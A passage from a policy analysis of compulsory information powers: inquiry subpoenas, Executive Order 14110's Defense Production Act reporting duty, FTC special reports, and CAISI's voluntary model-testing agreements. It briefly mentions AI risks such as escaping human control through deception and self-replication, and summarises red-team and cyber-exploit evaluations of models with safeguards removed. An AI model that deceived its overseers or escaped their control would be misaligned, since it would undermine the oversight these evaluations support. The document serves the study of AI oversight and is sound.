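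It is unclear how much of this the commission would have got by asking. The utility may have been sending some documents before the June subpoena. In July, Rogovin (1979), who directed a separate inquiry for the NRC, asked the utility's lawyers for every letter that had accompanied material sent to the Kemeny Commission, both before and after that subpoena. He also told them that he would serve a broad subpoena of his own but had agreed to proceed by specific written requests. The company could reduce its burden by cooperating, and Rogovin could use the subpoena if it stopped. Most compulsory powers probably work this way from day to day, which makes their effect hard to measure because the resulting letters look much like voluntary cooperation.

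### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 men and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 21 May, President Obama created a seven-member commission by executive order, led by Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator, and William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency for a Republican president. The order did not include subpoena power because a president cannot grant it by executive order, as the office of California congressman John Garamendi explained. The Supreme Court had applied the same limit on presidential power in the steel seizure case.

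A bill to fill the gap moved quickly at first. Lois Capps, a California Democrat, introduced it on 8 June, and the House passed it by 420 votes to 1 on 23 June, 33 days after Obama's order. ProPublica's *House Vote 382* records 169 Republicans in favour.

The bill was weaker than the 1979 law in a few ways. The Congressional Record's *Granting Subpoena Power to Commission Investigating BP Deepwater Oil Spill* (2010) shows that it covered witnesses, books, records and "other documents", but gave no right to inspect a site. The commission also had to notify the Attorney General before issuing any subpoena, and could not issue it if he objected that the testimony was likely to interfere with a criminal investigation or government litigation. Doc Hastings, who led the Republican side of the debate, supported the bill but complained that it set no firm deadline for the Attorney General, which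 mattered because the commission had six months to finish.

In the Senate, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that one objection can stop. On 29 September, Tom Coburn of Oklahoma said he would agree if she added a Republican proposal for a second oil spill commission. Shaheen declined, and Coburn objected. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--H.R. 5481* (2010), she said that this was her fourth attempt and that the co-chairs had told reporters the day before about resistance to giving full answers. The bill had near-unanimous support in the House, but the Senate never voted on it.

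The commission therefore had to persuade people to help. Its chief counsel, the trial lawyer Fred Bartlit, let the companies see and dispute his team's preliminary findings, and most of the companies cooperated. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), rig crew and shore-based engineers gave interviews, and many members of BP's well team were interviewed repeatedly. BP supplied the documents behind its own internal investigation. Transocean, which owned the rig, took investigators to see another rig. Halliburton, which had cemented the well, provided samples of cement materials, and Chevron tested cement for the commission.

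The cement was central to what went wrong. Bartlit's team concluded that it had failed to seal off the oil and gas at the bottom of the well. The team also found that some of Halliburton's own tests had shown the mixture to be unstable, and that later testing for the team raised more concerns. The team thus obtained evidence that embarrassed Halliburton with the company's own consent.

In December 2010, National Oilwell Varco refused to give the investigators software and other information they needed to recreate the displays that engineers saw just before the explosion. *National Oilwell Varco Withholding Key Information from Spill Commission* (2010), a press release from Ed Markey's office, announced that two members of Congress had written to the company to demand the material. The commission itself could only ask for it. Even the House bill might not have settled the matter, because a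 lawyer could have argued that working software was not a "document". The 1979 phrase "any evidence" would have left less room for that argument.

Bartlit also wanted the power to put people under oath. Around the time of the public hearings in November, he said he could only report what people had told him and called that power "damned important", in remarks that Ed Markey's office later circulated. But in 2011 his team wrote that the lack of a subpoena "did not meaningfully hinder" its work. The two statements are compatible, since he made the first while still gathering evidence. However, investigators have a reason to defend a finished inquiry as complete, so the team's later assessment deserves somewhat less weight.

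Part of the explanation is that other investigators had the subpoena power Bartlit lacked, and the commission benefited from it. The Coast Guard and the federal offshore drilling regulator were running a joint investigation under statutes that let them summon witnesses and take sworn testimony. They cooperated with the commission, and Bartlit's team reviewed material that other investigators had gathered. A company that refused Bartlit could not be confident of keeping the same facts from the Coast Guard.

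Later official findings give some support to the team's verdict. A federal inquiry's conclusions, published in September 2011, echoed the commission's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, contractors violated safety rules, U.S. inquiry finds* (2011). That inquiry had greater powers, so it should have found any fact the companies had hidden that would have changed the story. The commission's largest unanswered question was why the blowout preventer, the device meant to shut the well in an emergency, had failed. The answer depended on a forensic examination, which a subpoena to BP would not have sped up.

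Bartlit's team still called for a standing body with expertise, a clear mandate to find facts and the power to compel testimony and evidence, rather than relying on goodwill again. It suggested the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, as a model.

### The request for voter data

President Trump created the third commission, the Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity, with Executive Order 13799 on 11 May 2017, after claiming that millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Vice President Mike Pence chaired it, and Kris Kobach, the Kansas secretary of state, was vice chairman and did much of the work of running it. The order made the commission solely advisory. It directed federal agencies to cooperate with the commission, but the order could not require the states to do anything.

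On 28 June, Kobach wrote to every state and the District of Columbia asking for their voter rolls, including names, addresses, dates of birth, party, voting history since 2006 and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, so far as state law made them public. Officials in both parties were hostile to the request. Mississippi's Republican secretary of state said the commission could go jump in the Gulf of Mexico. Even Kansas, where Kobach was secretary of state, would not release the Social Security digits.

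The number of states that refused depends on what counts as refusing. In early July, CNN counted 44 states and the District of Columbia that had declined to provide at least some of the data. Kobach called that figure false and said that 14 states and the District had refused, 20 had agreed and 16 were reviewing the request. CNN's count includes states that were willing to send their public records but not the rest, and public records are arguably all the letter requested. Kobach's count is the better measure of outright refusal at that date, though he had an interest in keeping it low.

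No court ruled on whether a state had to comply, because nobody asked a court to force one to. The main suit instead challenged the collection itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued that the commission had to publish a privacy assessment before collecting the data, and on 10 July the commission asked states to hold off while the judge considered the case. On 24 July, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused to block the collection. She held that the commission only advised the president, so it was not an "agency" that the group could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but she said this might change if its powers grew. Kobach renewed his request two days later. The D.C. Circuit upheld the result on 26 December on the different ground that the group had not suffered the kind of injury the privacy law protects against.

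The commission thus lacked the power to compel the states and, for much the same reason, was hard to sue. An evaluation body inside a department would not necessarily be as hard to sue, because departments are agencies under the Act.

Two other rulings hurt the commission. In October a state judge temporarily barred Texas officials from handing over voter records. On 22 December, Kollar-Kotelly ordered the commission to share its documents with one of its members, Matthew Dunlap, Maine's Democratic secretary of state, who had sued after being shut out of its work. Trump dissolved the commission by executive order on 3 January 2018. He blamed the many states that had refused to provide basic information and said he did not want endless legal battles at taxpayers' expense. The commission had met twice and issued no report, and the states that refused faced no penalty.

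### What a subpoena changed

The clearest benefit of subpoena power in 1979 was that investigators did not need to know what they were looking for. A voluntary request usually has to name something, such as a cement sample or a test result, and Kemeny's staff could not have named Dunn's memo because they did not know it existed. The NRC's own inquiry might have found it eventually. Similarly, a developer might willingly lend CAISI a model for testing while nobody outside the company knows that an engineer once wrote an email raising concerns about it.

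The oath also mattered, though less visibly. Witnesses before the Kemeny Commission could be punished for lying under oath, whereas Bartlit had to present what people chose to tell him. A subpoena also gives investigators a way to respond when someone refuses to cooperate. National Oilwell Varco's refusal was a small problem for an inquiry with dozens of other sources, but a similar refusal would be a much larger problem for an evaluator whose only source is the developer.

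If Deepwater Horizon is a fair guide, the subpoena mattered less to the basic explanation of the Three Mile Island accident than Kemeny's story might suggest. The oil commission identified the failed cement and the management errors behind it without a subpoena.

That comparison has obvious problems, because the oil companies had strong reasons to talk. They faced possible prosecution and enormous claims, and other investigators could compel them to give information. Senator Byron Dorgan also observed in the September debate that BP, Transocean and Halliburton were blaming one another, so a company that stayed silent risked leaving its partners to explain what happened. A developer whose model has not yet harmed anyone has no one giving a competing account and faces much less public anger.

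The states in 2017 were different again because they were governments with their own privacy laws and voters, and many of their officials distrusted the commission's purpose. Even an act of Congress might not have ended their resistance, since the Constitution limits the federal government's power to make state officials carry out a federal programme. The commission's failure is therefore weak evidence of how a private company would respond to a request it considered reasonable.

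Congress also did not grant these powers at random. It acted for the Kemeny commission within weeks of a frightening accident, when both the House and Senate wanted answers. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-368* (1984) gave President Reagan's commission on organised crime the power to compel testimony nearly a year after he created it in July 1983. British ministers have sometimes converted an inquiry to statutory form partway through for similar reasons. An inquiry that gets subpoena power may be one that powerful people already wanted to succeed, and such an inquiry would probably have received more voluntary help anyway. The three cases differ in subject, parties and politics, so the effect of the legal power cannot be separated from the effect of that support.

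## Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies building the most powerful AI models. The Kemeny Commission had needed a new law from Congress before it could demand documents, but Biden relied on an existing one, the Defense Production Act of 1950. Truman's lawyers had called that statute too cumbersome for the steel crisis.

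No other president has tried so directly to bind AI developers by executive order. The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months and ended before any court ruled on it.

### What section 4.2 required

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) consisted almost entirely of instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 reached outside the government. It gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from model developers and owners of large computing clusters.

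The developers' reporting duty applied to any company building, or showing an intent to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Models with such capabilities met the definition even if safeguards blocked their use in the public version.

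That definition has an obvious practical problem, which is that a company cannot know what a model will be able to do before training it. The order therefore left Commerce to write technical conditions and set interim thresholds based on computing power:

- For most models, the duty began at 10^26 operations (individual calculations) in training. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest public model at the time, at about a fifth of that, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation.

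- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it began at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower.

- For computing clusters, it applied to machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is up to about 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that developers then used for training.

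A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days and one of 10^23 operations in 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their maximum, but the biological threshold of 10^23 was low enough to cover work by an academic group or a small company.

Developers had to report three kinds of information for as long as they were building such models. They had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the safety measures they had taken and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm. NIST was to write guidance on these tests, and until it did, companies had to report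 any testing they had done on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Cluster owners, whether companies, universities or individuals, had to report only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The order did not require developers to run any tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help make a pathogen had no results to hand over. It also did not require anyone to give the government a model, let officials try one, or wait before releasing one. The weights clause required companies to report who held the weights and how well they were protected, but not to provide a copy. Commerce was founding CAISI in the same few weeks, but section 4.2 gave the power to demand reports to the Secretary, not to CAISI's testers.

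A separate part of section 4.2 concerned foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services. Biden relied on IEEPA for that part, the emergency statute at issue in the later tariff case.

### The power in section 705

Biden cited the Defense Production Act without naming a section. The Commerce Department later cited section 705, codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4555. That section allows the president, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information from any person, require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The demand must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to the enforcement or administration of the Act. The section also expressly covers information for studies of whether the country's industrial base can support the national defense.

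Congress requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they start it, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials generally may not publish the information it gives them, and an official who wilfully breaks this rule commits a crime.

If a company refuses, the government can issue a subpoena and ask a federal district court to enforce it. It can also prosecute, because wilful failure to comply is an offence punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. Companies probably comply because they risk contempt and an executive could personally face prison.

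Using this section to require regular safety reports took several steps of reasoning. Since 2003, the Act's definition of national defense has included protecting critical infrastructure, which it defines to include "cyber-based" systems. Military suppliers were starting to build AI into their equipment, so the companies that make the models, and the computing clusters they run on, could count as part of the industrial base. To assess that base, officials need to know who can build such models, whether a foreign government could steal them, and whether they are reliable, since a model that misbehaves or is easy to hijack is a poor component for a weapon or a power grid. The reports would have to be regular because companies train new models every few months, and a single survey would soon be out of date.

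Most of these steps are fairly ordinary. The one about reliability matters most, because it treats a safety test as a fact about industrial supply. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement of a more typical use of the Act, a survey of about 500 manufacturers. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department wanted to find out which costs and delays were holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) across the defense industry. Under Executive Order 14110, by contrast, officials asked a handful of companies how dangerous their products might be, with no end date.

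### From a survey to a proposed rule

Commerce's 90-day deadline fell in late January 2024. On 29 January the White House announced that the department had used the Act to compel the developers of the most powerful systems to report, especially on their safety tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls and industrial-base surveys, handled this work. BIS later described this first round as a pilot survey. The government did not publish the answers or say which companies had supplied them.

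On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting requirement permanent. A company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it was carrying out, or planned to carry out within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it was acquiring a large cluster. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would cover the topics in the order, plus a broad final category for other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. A company that reported once and then had nothing further to report would have to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters.

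The bureau also narrowed the duty by raising the minimum network speed for covered clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the lower threshold for biological models. It said it knew of no more than 15 companies above the remaining thresholds. Dropping the biological threshold spared small laboratories some paperwork, but it also exempted models that had worried Biden's advisers enough to set a threshold a thousand times lower for them.

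BIS took public comments for 30 days but never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything the government had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Because the order had been revoked and the rule was never finished, developers had no continuing duty to report.

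No court ruled on section 4.2, and no company is publicly known to have refused to answer the survey. This is weak evidence that the reporting duty compelled companies to answer. Seven leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release and share information about risks, so the survey mostly asked for things they had already agreed to provide. The answers stayed confidential, and a public fight would have taken far more effort than the few weeks of staff time needed to respond. As with the Three Mile Island utility's letters to investigators, the companies may have answered because they feared the penalty or because they were willing to cooperate. A company that objected also had good reason to wait for the final rule or the election.

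### Whether the order exceeded the Act

The fullest argument that the reporting duty exceeded the Defense Production Act came from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, accepts that section 705 is broad and would give a president significant discretion to require reports from AI developers. But she argues that a president can use that discretion only for the Act's purpose, which she reads as ensuring that critical goods are available for national defense.

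Mehra supports this with the history of the Defense Production Act. Truman and Eisenhower used it to put military orders first and expand mining. Ford used it to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump used it in 2020 to get ventilators made. Congress widened the definition of national defense several times, adding energy in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Presidents still mostly used the act to get more of something, or to get it sooner. AI was not in short supply, and Biden was using the act to collect "abstract knowledge" about it. She suspects that the reports were meant to inform future regulation, which Congress had not authorized.

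She also thinks a court might apply the major questions doctrine. She has no figure for the cost of complying but cites detailed disclosures, possible product delays, and the 694 AI bills state legislators introduced in 2024 as signs that the subject is politically important.

Some of Mehra's argument is persuasive, but much of it relies on the wrong part of the order. She argues that the reporting duty rested on vague worries about bias, fraud and displaced workers, but the passages she quotes come from the order's opening sections on purpose and policy. Section 4.2 states its own purpose, which is the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The tests it named dealt with biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, not bias or jobs.

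The objection about abstract knowledge also seems weak against section 705, because Congress wrote the section to collect information and explicitly mentioned industry studies. Other parts of the Act depend on a shortage. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president may use the power to put government orders first only after finding that a material is scarce and critical. Section 705 has no such requirement, presumably because officials need to ask questions to find out whether anything is scarce.

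The major questions argument has become harder to make since Mehra wrote. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, whereas section 705 mentions reports, records and inspections. Quarterly reports from at most 15 companies are also a small burden next to a tariff on nearly all imports. A judge who thought the rule was a first step towards licensing AI might disagree, but the rule did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

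Mehra's case is strongest on the purpose of the reports. The stated aim, to "ensure and verify" that AI is safe, is how a safety regulator would describe its job. Industry studies also usually end with a report on the industry, whereas this reporting duty had no end date and included a catch-all question about safety. Had the rule become final and a developer sued, a court would probably have upheld the questions about planned training, clusters and the security of weights. Those are close to what the Act's surveys have always covered, which is who can make a product, where, and how exposed they are to an enemy. It is less certain that a court would have upheld the questions about red-team results. Results on cyberattacks and biological weapons have a fairly direct link to defense, but the link is weaker for a test of whether a model can influence "virtual events".

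The two sides of the overreach debate are closer than they first appear. Mehra writes that courts would probably defer to President Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a defense against foreign adversaries. The order would need a clear connection to the country's defense capabilities, a specific and identifiable threat, and measures that serve a tangible defense need. She takes the connection requirement from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, the ruling against President Clinton's order on striker replacements. An order drafted to meet those conditions could repeat many of Biden's questions, but it would have to explain more precisely why the Pentagon or the power grid requires the answers.

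### Whether section 705 is in force

Section 705 is in force as of 5 December 2026, but only until 11 December unless Congress acts. Most of the Defense Production Act has an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950. The recent renewals have been short:

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Let the Act lapse, then revived it in November |
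| 30 January 2026 | Extended it in the annual defense authorization act of December 2025 |
| 30 September 2026 | Extended it in a stopgap spending law |
| 11 December 2026 | No extension yet |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and its 2026 update give the two middle dates. The current date is in section 2004 of the stopgap bill, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026). President Trump signed the bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

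Another short extension of the Defense Production Act is the most likely outcome. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers had not agreed on a plan when they returned to Washington on 30 November, but that a further stopgap looked inevitable. On 5 December Representative Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, predicted a stopgap lasting into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. Neither forecast mentions the Act, but the last stopgap included it and both parties have reasons to keep it. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for programmes under the Act in fiscal year 2027. The administration is also spending a $1 billion fund from 2025 on energy projects, including $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's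 *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

If the Act lapsed, it would be unclear whether section 705 still applied. The section gives the president its power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the expiry clause ends everything in that part of the Act except a few named provisions, and section 705 isn't one of them. The government could argue that the two-year extension is meant for this situation, and a company could reply that a section cannot extend itself after Congress has ended it. The Act has lapsed only twice in the past 40 years, but a developer that received a demand during a lapse would have a plausible reason to delay complying.

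Congress is considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), which would extend the statute to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The bill would restrict the power to prioritize government orders to declared emergencies but leave the information power almost unchanged. One exception is that the president could no longer use section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, so an evaluator's demand for raw logs of users' conversations with a model might be unlawful.

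### What a new order could require

A president who wanted to revive the duty would not need a new statute. Commerce could start with a one-off survey under the industrial-base rules it already has, as it did in 2024, and write a regulation if it wanted reports every quarter. Under section 705 the department could reasonably ask for:

- planned training runs and the computing power behind them

- who holds the weights, and how the company protects them from theft

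- the results of tests the company has already run, at least on cyberattacks and weapons

- a description of the training data, if officials could explain why the industrial-base study needs it

The Defense Production Act also allowed the government to put company staff under oath. Fred Bartlit had wanted that power for the oil spill inquiry, and Biden's order did not use it.

The company could raise some new objections. The Act's regulations must ensure that no agency already has adequate data. If CAISI has tested the same model under a voluntary agreement, a developer could argue that Commerce should first ask CAISI, which is part of the department. That argument would not work for information that testing cannot reveal, such as an unannounced training run.

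Whether section 705 could compel access to a model is much less certain. The government's strongest textual argument rests on the power to inspect "premises or property". A model on a company's servers is the company's property, and running test prompts through it arguably inspects it, much as an official might switch on a machine in a factory. A government lawyer might go further and argue that weights are numbers and therefore "information" that the president may obtain. Judges would probably resist that reading, because it would let the government use a power to ask questions to take a company's most valuable asset. A demand for supervised testing on the developer's own computers would have a better chance than a demand for a copy of the weights.

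Even then, the developer could release the model during the dispute. Section 705 does not let the government delay a product, and a company that answered every question truthfully would have met its duty, whatever the answers showed. The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic had little to do with Section 705, because it concerned the terms on which the company would supply its models.

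A reporting order of this kind would still be far more legally secure than the hypothetical order to submit models to CAISI before release. As long as its questions stayed close to defense, the president would be acting with authority from Congress, which is the first of Justice Jackson's categories.

### The Federal Trade Commission's special reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has had a power similar to Commerce's since 1914. Section 6(b) of its founding act lets it order companies to file reports or answer specific questions in writing about their business, conduct, practices and management. The Supreme Court's 1950 Morton Salt ruling is directly about this power, because the commission relied on section 6(b) when it demanded reports from the company.

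A company that ignores an order first receives a notice of default. If it still hasn't complied after 30 days, it owes a daily penalty of about $700, which Congress originally set at $100 and which has since been adjusted for inflation. Six months of penalties would total roughly $126,000. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, which is a more serious threat to a large developer.

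The FTC has used section 6(b) on AI companies under both President Biden and President Trump. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their investments and partnerships with one another, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Among other things, it asked how they measure, test and monitor harmful effects before and after release, especially on children.

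Eight months after President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, his appointees at the FTC were using compulsory power to ask some of the same developers how they test their products, a question similar to the order's about red-team results. The FTC's inquiry had a different subject and was a single request rather than a permanent duty. But a statute plainly covered the inquiry, and the dispute over whether safety testing counts as national defense never came up.

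An evaluation body could benefit from the FTC's section 6(b) power only indirectly. CAISI cannot issue a section 6(b) order because the FTC's commissioners must vote for one, and they would want it to relate to the agency's own work. Children's safety and misleading product claims fit easily. A model's ability to design a pathogen fits less well, though the statute's terms "conduct" and "practices" are broad. Section 6(b) produces written answers, so it could not get testers access to a model.

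Sharing the answers would also be difficult, because the FTC may pass confidential business information to law enforcement agencies that promise to protect it, and CAISI is not a law enforcement agency. It would probably be more workable for CAISI's staff to help the commission write the questions and interpret the replies. Unlike section 705, section 6(b) has no expiry date, so the commission could do this even if Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse on 11 December.

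## CAISI and its voluntary testing agreements

CAISI has no information power like the president's or the FTC's, so it relies on agreements that developers sign by choice.

### Three names and one list of tasks

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of President Biden signing Executive Order 14110. The order told NIST to write guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI but did not mention an institute. The department set one up inside NIST with staff, money and legal authority it already had. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the institute carried on, because a Commerce Secretary does not need an executive order to run a unit inside NIST.

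Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and he gave the center six tasks. President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and the unit then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

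NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as before, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". One is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Another is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. None of the six involves requiring a company to do anything.

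### The statutes it rests on

CAISI works under the NIST Act, the much-amended 1901 law that created what is now NIST, and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which added a section on AI to the NIST Act. Neither act mentions CAISI. The NIST Act lets the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, carry out research, maintain measurement standards, run laboratories and sign contracts. These powers are enough for CAISI to test models that developers provide voluntarily.

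In cybersecurity, the closest earlier parallel, Congress told NIST to support a "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led set of standards" for protecting critical infrastructure. It also barred federal, state and local agencies from using information that companies share for that work to regulate those companies. That bar may not cover CAISI's model tests, but a developer whose results reached a regulator would argue that it does.

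The 2020 act follows the same pattern for AI. NIST must develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and it may support "best practices and voluntary standards". The provision closest to CAISI's daily work lets the director set up testbeds, in coordination with the private sector, to study how AI systems fail or are attacked. The AI section uses "shall" only to impose duties on NIST or its director, not on developers.

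Congress has passed at least one law that covers what happens when companies decline a Commerce Department request. The provision, part of a packaging law, appears in a list of NIST's authorities compiled by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. When package sizes multiply, the Secretary asks manufacturers to help write a voluntary standard. If they don't produce one within a year, the Secretary reports to Congress and recommends whether to legislate. A company's refusal to work with CAISI leaves the department in a similar position, but without the requirement to report to Congress.

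The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that no federal law gave any agency broad regulatory authority over AI. Congress funds CAISI each year, but the Supreme Court's treatment of the clearance programme in *Greene v. McElroy* suggests that this funding is weak evidence of power over companies. In a June draft bill, the House Science Committee (2026) proposed that the Secretary study "any additional authority the Center should have", which is some indication that its members think the Center has little authority now.

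### What the agreements provide

The institute signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements alongside its British counterpart.

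Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. At the same time, NIST disclosed that it had renegotiated the first two agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta and Amazon, which also build large models, appear in neither announcement.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some covered advanced models that their developers had still not released. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which matters for the most sensitive questions. A tester can hardly check whether a model knows government secrets about nuclear weapons without using classified information.

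The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a rare view of this access in use. CAISI and UK AISI compared Kimi K3 with leading American models, which they tested with system-level safeguards switched off. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable American model tested achieved the most serious kind of software exploit on an average of 20 out of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The public versions of the American models have these safeguards on, so an ordinary customer running the same tasks would have met refusals and probably measured much lower performance from them.

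The agreements' legal force is less clear than their results, because NIST's announcements describe them without publishing their terms. The technology journalist Fiona Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the first two "non-legally binding". NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, describes companies as partners "on a voluntary basis". The label "memorandum of understanding" does not settle whether an agreement is binding, since a judge would look at whether both sides meant to be bound. But even a binding agreement to lend a model for free would be hard to enforce. The government would struggle to put a monetary value on a test that never took place, and judges rarely order a company to continue a research partnership it wants to leave.

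So either side can probably end the arrangement at any time. A developer can stop sending models, and NIST can stop testing them, on its own or on White House orders. The 2024 agreements survived a change of president and a renegotiation, which suggests that the companies get something they value. They get free testing by people with security clearances, early warning of problems and a friendly office inside the government. A company might also prefer a weak evaluator it already knows to a stronger, unfamiliar one. In June 2026, OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal report.

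### When a developer declines

Suppose a developer with an agreement plans to release a new model in three weeks. CAISI asks for access to a version without safeguards for two of those weeks, and asks which biological data the company removed before training. The developer provides the ordinary version, but declines to provide the one without safeguards and does not answer the question about data.

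If a company refuses a request, CAISI can ask for less. It might offer to test the unprotected version of a model on the company's own servers with company staff watching, or settle for a list of excluded topics instead of the datasets. Many refusals probably end in a compromise that outsiders never hear about.

If the company still declines, CAISI cannot issue a subpoena, send inspectors, impose a fine or delay the release. It could ask the Justice Department to sue over the agreement, but the government would have to show that the agreement was binding and covered this request. The company would argue that its promise of access to "major new models" does not cover every version of them.

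Lying would be much riskier for the company. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give an agency false information about something material, even when the person was free to say nothing. An employee who told CAISI that the company had removed data on dangerous pathogens, knowing that it hadn't, could face prosecution. A company with something to hide is therefore safest staying silent, which carries no penalty.

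Once a model is public, CAISI can buy access like anyone else, as long as the company's terms of use allow the tests. This works well for some models. CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, and NIST mentions no help from Moonshot. They tested the model before its weights were due to be released, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But they could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. An American model with effective filters would be harder to assess this way, and CAISI would still not know what data it was trained on.

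CAISI can also take the problem to officials with more power, who decide for their own reasons whether to act. The Commerce Secretary could include the data question in a Defense Production Act survey, and purchasing officials could refuse to buy the product. The NSA might already be examining the model under Executive Order 14409.

CAISI's remaining option is publicity. It could announce that a company had refused, provided it left out trade secrets, and this might embarrass a company that advertises its commitment to safety. But it would also show every other developer that talking to CAISI can lead to bad publicity. There is no public record of CAISI having made such an announcement, and since June 2026 it would presumably have needed the White House's approval to do so.

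### Asking ten companies the same question

The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which Congress rewrote in 1995, also limits CAISI's requests for information, even when answering is voluntary. It requires federal agencies to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, before they ask the same questions of ten or more people or companies outside the government.

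The agency first publishes its draft questions and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends them to OMB, which must allow 30 more days for comment and has up to 60 days to decide. At full length, the process takes about four months, plus the time spent writing the questions. This is only a nuisance for a standing questionnaire, because an approval can last up to three years, but it is too slow to be much use for a question about a model coming out next month. The agency can use an emergency procedure if it justifies doing so.

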